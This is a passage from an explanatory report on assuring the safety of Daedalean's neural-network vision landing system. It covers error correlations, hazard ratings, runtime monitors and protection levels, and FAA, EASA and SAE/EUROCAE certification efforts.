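At this frame rate, five misses take 0.8 seconds and ten take 1.7 seconds, both shorter than the 3 seconds for which the extractor's errors persisted. In an extreme case, the detector might have a 10% chance of missing the runway throughout each 3-second block. Five minutes contain 100 such blocks, so the chance of at least one loss would be more than 99.9% under either rule. The correlation was measured on the extractor's errors, and the detector's misses may behave differently. But glare or a patch of haze lasts for many frames, so 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ is not a credible failure rate without measurements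 on the detector itself.

The calculation for false runways has a similar weakness, because it assumes that false detections appear at random places in the image. Under that assumption, if each frame has a 10% chance of a false detection and a track requires five in a row within the same 1% of the image, the probability of a false track is at most 10⁻¹⁵. But a river with two bridges looks like a runway in every frame. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the false detections in flight were of this persistent kind, which the formula does not cover. They expect better training data to remove these errors.

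### Comparing the errors with the hazards

The hazard analysis lists ways runway detection, landing guidance and monitoring could fail, and rates the effect of each. With a pilot in charge, most failures are rated minor because the pilot can ignore the display and land by eye, but wrong guidance without a warning is rated major. In an autonomous aircraft, the same failure is rated catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground. Guidance therefore needs assurance level A in an autonomous aircraft, but only level C with a pilot.

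| Failure | Advising a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| All monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The major rating assumes that the pilot will notice "erratic behaviour" by looking outside and correct the approach. But a wrong runway width or a constant error in the network produces smooth guidance that is in the wrong place, which a pilot may take longer to notice. Under Balduzzi and colleagues' classification, a mild form of this failure occurred on the test day, when a wrong database entry shifted the guidance and there was no monitor to give a warning.

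Daedalean and the FAA state that autonomous landing requires an independent monitor to cross-check the guidance against other sensor data. The extractor's uncertainty score cannot serve as this monitor because it comes from the same networks and camera as the guidance.

They also drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, for two failures seen in flight. The tree for wrong guidance lists a wrong runway, an object that is not a runway, and wrong database dimensions as possible causes. It has no separate branch for a bad measurement of the correct runway, though this may come under the broad entry "incorrect derived quantities on a track". Neither tree includes probabilities.

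The argument is therefore incomplete at its last step. Balduzzi and colleagues name the quantities that need targets, such as the probability that the output is still marked valid when the guidance error is too large, but they give no targets and do not calculate these probabilities for the complete system. The 10⁻⁷ in the error bound cannot substitute for them because it is the risk of drawing a misleading test set, whereas safety targets are failure rates in operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* gives the target for large transport aircraft as at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours.

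### Later work on uncertainty and runtime checks

Romeo Valentin, a co-author of the 2021 report, has since worked on several of these gaps with colleagues at Stanford University. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways of estimating how uncertainty in the runway corners affects uncertainty in the aircraft's pose. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adds a check on whether the corners are consistent with one another.

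The check works because four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers in a pose. Software finds the pose that best fits the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and compares those positions with the network's predictions. If the differences are too large for the predicted uncertainties, it rejects the image. When Valentin and colleagues simulated a 184 m error in the position of the runway's far end, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

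The VLS as designed could not use this check, because its six measurements exactly determine the six numbers in the pose. Any set of six measurements fits some pose perfectly, which leaves no extra measurement to check the pose against. A different choice of measurements could provide redundancy, but if it relied on corners, trees and weather could hide them.

Valentin and colleagues also warn that the network can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images, and that the check is weaker when the errors in the corners are correlated. If all four corners shift together, the check may miss the error. They call for further validation on real images.

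A position can pass a consistency check and still be wrong by an unknown amount. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a limit on that error for each image. Their method finds the single faulty corner that would shift the position most while remaining hard to detect, and adds a margin for ordinary noise. If the resulting limit is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable. A limit for each image is much closer to what a hazard analysis needs than a limit on the average error over all images.

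The first results show that that standard is hard to meet. In a simulation with a runway 50 m wide and one pixel of noise, the limit on the distance error was more than 700 m when the aircraft was 2 km away. The limits on the sideways and height errors were between 24 and 52 m, and an aircraft on a three-degree descent is only about 105 m up there. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, the limits fell to less than 140 m for distance, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. Using thirty points along the runway instead of four also reduced the limit on the distance error at 1 km, from over 400 m to less than 26 m.

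These figures assume a one in 10,000 chance that the network misplaces any given corner, and that errors at different corners are independent. Bruvik and colleagues point out that historical fault records exist for satellite navigation but not for neural networks.

Other researchers have worked on the uncertainty estimates and the rejection of unsuitable images. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network. It finds that a normal distribution describes the errors on runway images well, and attributes this to the limited variety of landing views. This finding partly supports the assumption behind the 2021 error bound, although it comes from a different network.

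*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checks on operating conditions, on whether the input resembles the training data, and on whether the model is behaving abnormally. The VLS's uncertainty score is a check on the model by these definitions, because it uses the network's output. A low score would then not be evidence that the image resembles the training data.

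*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance* addresses the case in which an image meets the operating conditions and the networks agree, but they have missed the features that matter. Its monitor checks inside the network for signs of runway edges, markings and similar features, and rejects the image if it finds too few. On an artificial dataset, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of suitable from unsuitable images. If this result holds in real flights, the monitor could help with unfamiliar runways, where the VLS's uncertainty estimates were least reliable.

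None of these methods solves the problem of errors that persist from frame to frame. The corner checks and protection levels treat each image separately, so a filter that combines their results over time would still need a model, based on measurements, of how errors in successive frames are correlated.

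## How the work relates to the FAA's plans for assuring AI

Two of the project's goals were to test the W-shaped process against the intent of the FAA's certification processes and to inform the agency's policy on machine learning. The 2021 report addresses the first goal in a short chapter that fits learning assurance into the standards avionics developers already follow. Progress on the second goal depends on what the FAA has done since.

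### Fitting learning assurance into existing standards

Avionics often combine software, which is developed under the standard DO-178C, with complex electronic hardware, which is developed under DO-254, so engineers divide the system's requirements between the two. Daedalean proposed a third type of requirement, for data, which covers the inputs and conditions the network must handle and so shapes the model's design. The software or hardware that runs the network still has ordinary requirements, such as how many layers it must support.

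An item cannot consist only of data requirements, because nobody could verify it independently. A neural network is therefore always part of a software or hardware item. Developers would follow the usual standard for the software or hardware and the W-shaped process for the data requirements. Equipment without a neural network would need no new methods.

The developer would also write a Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, telling the regulator how the project will meet each objective. It resembles the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification that developers already write under DO-178C, and could be part of that plan. Some of its objectives, such as those on explaining the system's output, may apply to the whole system or aircraft, not just the network.

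Daedalean then compared learning assurance with DO-178C's ten groups of objectives. Six groups need additional evidence, while the other four, including quality assurance and the review of high-level requirements, do not. The table shows three of the six and one of the four.

| DO-178C objectives | Conventional evidence | What learning assurance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Records of versions and changes | Nothing |
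| Verifying the code | Code reviews, and a trace from the code to low-level requirements | An analysis of the network's performance, including its robustness and generalization |
| Testing | Test cases for all requirements, typically run on the aircraft's hardware | A separate test set, run on the trained model and again on the installed one |
| Checking the tests | Proof that the tests cover the requirements and exercise the code | An analysis of whether the test set covers the operating conditions |

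The last row replaces code coverage, which means little for neural networks. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise so they can find untested parts. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Whether the images cover the operating conditions is a more sensible question, but it is harder to answer because weather, light and scenery do not form a finite list as lines of code do.

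Tracing code to requirements can reveal code that serves no requirement. The performance analysis in the second row has no equivalent check, so a network that scores well may still do things that nobody asked for.

The comparison shows what evidence a developer would need, but Daedalean did not produce all of it. The last two rows depend on a test set, which the project never made. The report also doesn't include an FAA verdict on whether the process meets the agency's intent. Its introduction lists a concluding section, but the final chapter is the safety assessment.

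### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA set out its plans in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, two years after it published the study. In the presentation *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, traces the plans to a 2022 recommendation from the FAA's research advisory committee. Writing began in May 2023, and the head of aviation safety signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024.

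The roadmap has seven principles. Developers should use existing aviation safety requirements unless these prove inadequate, and the FAA will focus on safety, leaving wider social effects to others. The FAA will treat AI as a tool for which its designer is responsible, never as a copilot. "Learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, need different methods from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA also intends to move in small steps, gain experience where failures would do least harm, and use standards that industry has agreed on.

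The VLS fits most of the FAA's plans for assuring AI. Its networks do not change in flight, and Daedalean used the existing hazard categories and assurance levels. But the FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Daedalean rated wrong guidance without a warning as major, even with a pilot in charge, which is one category above that.

The FAA also agrees with Daedalean that a designer cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements. It divides the solution into two steps, first assuring the trained model as a mathematical function and then assuring its implementation, a step it calls "entirely traditional". The W-shaped process is divided similarly, but Daedalean treats the second step as less routine because converting a network to run on the aircraft can change its output.

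These similarities do not show that the study influenced the FAA. The roadmap mentions neither Daedalean nor the CoDANN reports, and it does not use the term "learning assurance". The FAA credits meetings with industry and other regulators, and refers to several completed research projects without naming them, one of which may be the VLS study. But anyone applying DO-178C to a neural network runs into the same problem with traceability, and The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, saw the roadmap as following an emerging industry consensus. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* had reported that the research was expected to help shape certification requirements, but the roadmap does not confirm that it did.

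The FAA planned the following steps for learned systems on aircraft:

| Planned step | Target date in the 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Draft policy asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early | End of 2024 |
| Draft memo on what applicants and the FAA should consider | End of 2024 |
| Research on unexpected behaviour and on testing whole systems | End of 2025 |
| Position papers on particular uses of AI | Early 2026 |
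| Research on numerical methods for analysing performance | Mid-2026 |
| Advisory circulars, the FAA's general guidance on compliance | None |

The FAA thought internationally agreed methods for assuring the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

Two research topics in the FAA's plans bear on problems with the VLS. One is a collection of unexpected behaviors of learned systems, so that designers can plan for them. The VLS's tracking of a river is an obvious example. The other is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system's output and a secondary system can take over. The FAA asks why the secondary system should be only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance. That question is awkward for autonomous landing with the VLS, which needs an independent monitor, because an aircraft with satellite navigation reliable enough to check the camera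 could simply navigate by satellite.

### Learning from individual projects

While the FAA develops general guidance, it uses issue papers, which record how a particular applicant will deal with a novel certification problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe an early example. Collins used a small neural network to replace a slow calculation in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function has assurance level D.

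Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance in an approved issue paper. This shows that a neural network can fit into the existing certification system, at least when its failure would have only minor consequences. However, the agreement covers what evidence is needed and does not approve a product.

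The VLS would be a harder case for reasons besides its higher assurance level. The Collins network replaces a calculation, so engineers can use the original algorithm to find the right answer for a given input. No algorithm gives the right answer for a new runway photograph, so people have to label it, and they can make mistakes.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. Daedalean's study contributes something on each.

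| Characteristic | What the FAA wants to know | Closest evidence for the VLS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones | Errors on six validation sets |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating conditions | Test flights, with the out-of-distribution check switched off |
| Expected error | How large errors will be in use | A limit on the average error, calculated mainly from familiar runways |
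| Confidence | How good the output is, in statistical terms | The uncertainty that the networks predict |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | The blurring experiments |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A grid of 1,000 flight positions, about 700 of them with data |

Daedalean was therefore asking much the same questions several years earlier. Its answers would not satisfy a regulator. They are weakest for unfamiliar runways, and none comes from certifiable equipment, while the FAA wants evidence about the system that will fly.

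Daedalean kept pursuing commercial products after the study. In August 2022 it appointed Yemaya Bordain president of its American business, based in Phoenix. According to Avionics News (2023), the avionics manufacturer Honeywell invested an undisclosed amount in Daedalean and agreed to partner with it on autonomous take-off and landing, navigation without GPS, and collision avoidance. A certification project of its own would let the company shape FAA practice more directly than a research report would, because the agency plans to base its general policy on what it learns from such projects.

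### Arguing for properties of the product

The FAA has also funded a different approach, called Overarching Properties, which it is exploring with NASA. A developer argues that the finished product has three properties:

- *intent*: the definition of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what people need from it;
- *correctness*: the product does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions;
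- *innocuity*: anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Each argument rests on stated premises, and the developer supplies evidence for every premise. The FAA considers the approach promising where traditional methods do not fit, and regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Daedalean's comparison with DO-178C leaves a gap on innocuity.

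With FAA sponsorship, researchers at GE have developed such arguments for neural networks. They began with a level D system and then chose a much more demanding case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes that second case. It carries the same notice as Daedalean's report, that it is not FAA policy.

The hypothetical system steers the aircraft after touchdown so that its nose points along the centre of the runway. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit, which contains a filter for unsuitable images and a neural network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between the two. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

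Paul and colleagues rate both wrong steering and a loss of steering as catastrophic, so they assume level A. In the VLS analysis, a loss of guidance is minor if there is a warning, even without a pilot. An aircraft in the air may be able to abandon the approach, but one rolling on a runway at speed has little time to do anything else.

They then trace these hazards to the network. One possible cause is a slightly distorted image that produces a wrong estimate. Another is a change in the input, such as a recalibrated sensor, that makes the filter reject the images and leaves the system without an estimate. A filter that prevents wrong estimates can therefore also cause the loss of estimates, which matters more here than on an approach where the pilot can look out of the window.

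The evidence about the network itself is thin. Its data come from a flight simulator and cover one type of aircraft, one runway and only one of the three cameras, the one on the right wing. Preprocessing shrinks each image to 8 × 16 pixels, compared with 128 × 128 for the VLS's runway extractor. The network trained on all four conditions had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, against 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, afternoon and overcast conditions. These limits are acceptable in a study of how to construct an argument, but the study does not show that anyone could complete the argument for a real level A system. Paul and colleagues accept that the approach needs further work to be robust and practical.

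The two approaches would assess the VLS differently. Under the W-shaped process, a regulator asks whether Daedalean defined the operating space, kept its datasets separate and measured the gap on new data. Daedalean could have done much of this and still have a network that performs badly on unfamiliar runways. The process does require performance targets, so a certification project should stop if the network misses them, but a reviewer could give too much weight to completed steps. An argument for correctness starts from the result. If the system is supposed to work on any suitable runway in its database, large errors on runways excluded from training contradict that claim.

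In an argument about a system's properties, the developer chooses the premises and a regulator has to judge whether they are sufficient. Two reviewers might disagree, so a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy them. A standard process is more predictable and makes projects easier to compare.

In practice, developers would probably need both an argument for correctness and the W-shaped process. The argument requires independent test data, accurate labels and a well-defined operating space, and the process is one way to produce them.

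### The joint standard and Europe's rules

Learning assurance has had more visible success in a standard that industry and regulators are writing together. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's draft standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it uses learning assurance and a W-shaped development path like the one in EASA's guidance.

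Daedalean is linked to the standard through EASA, which acknowledged drawing on the CoDANN projects for its first guidance. This acknowledgment supports Daedalean's claim that its reports partly led to the guidance, but it does not show that the FAA study contributed anything further to the standard.

According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled data before entering service, and only at assurance level C or below. The edition could therefore cover the VLS as an aid to a pilot, but not as an autonomous landing system. It would not cover GE's level A system either.

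Progress on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new publication target of 31 December.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the system that goes into the aircraft. The W-shaped process and Overarching Properties differ on the same issue. The FAA takes part in the committee and may still accept the standard, but it might ask for more evidence about the finished product. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time to support its own rules.

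Those rules are not yet final. EASA publishes its AI guidance as concept papers, which become binding only when it applies their objectives to a particular project, for example through special conditions. Avionics News overstated the legal force of EASA's 2021 guidance when it reported that the guidance "requires compliance" with the W-shaped process. EASA will not initially accept networks at level A or B.

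In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference in September 2026 still describes the specifications as a proposal. It also says that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it, which is the central idea of learning assurance.

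Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of its concept paper in June, which would extend its guidance to systems closer to the autonomous use of the VLS. The draft covers advanced automation in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Consultation closed on 12 August.

A company that wants to sell a system like the VLS in both the United States and Europe therefore has no single accepted method to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that it may have to do much of the certification work twice, and they recommend joint pilot projects in which the FAA and EASA review the same system.
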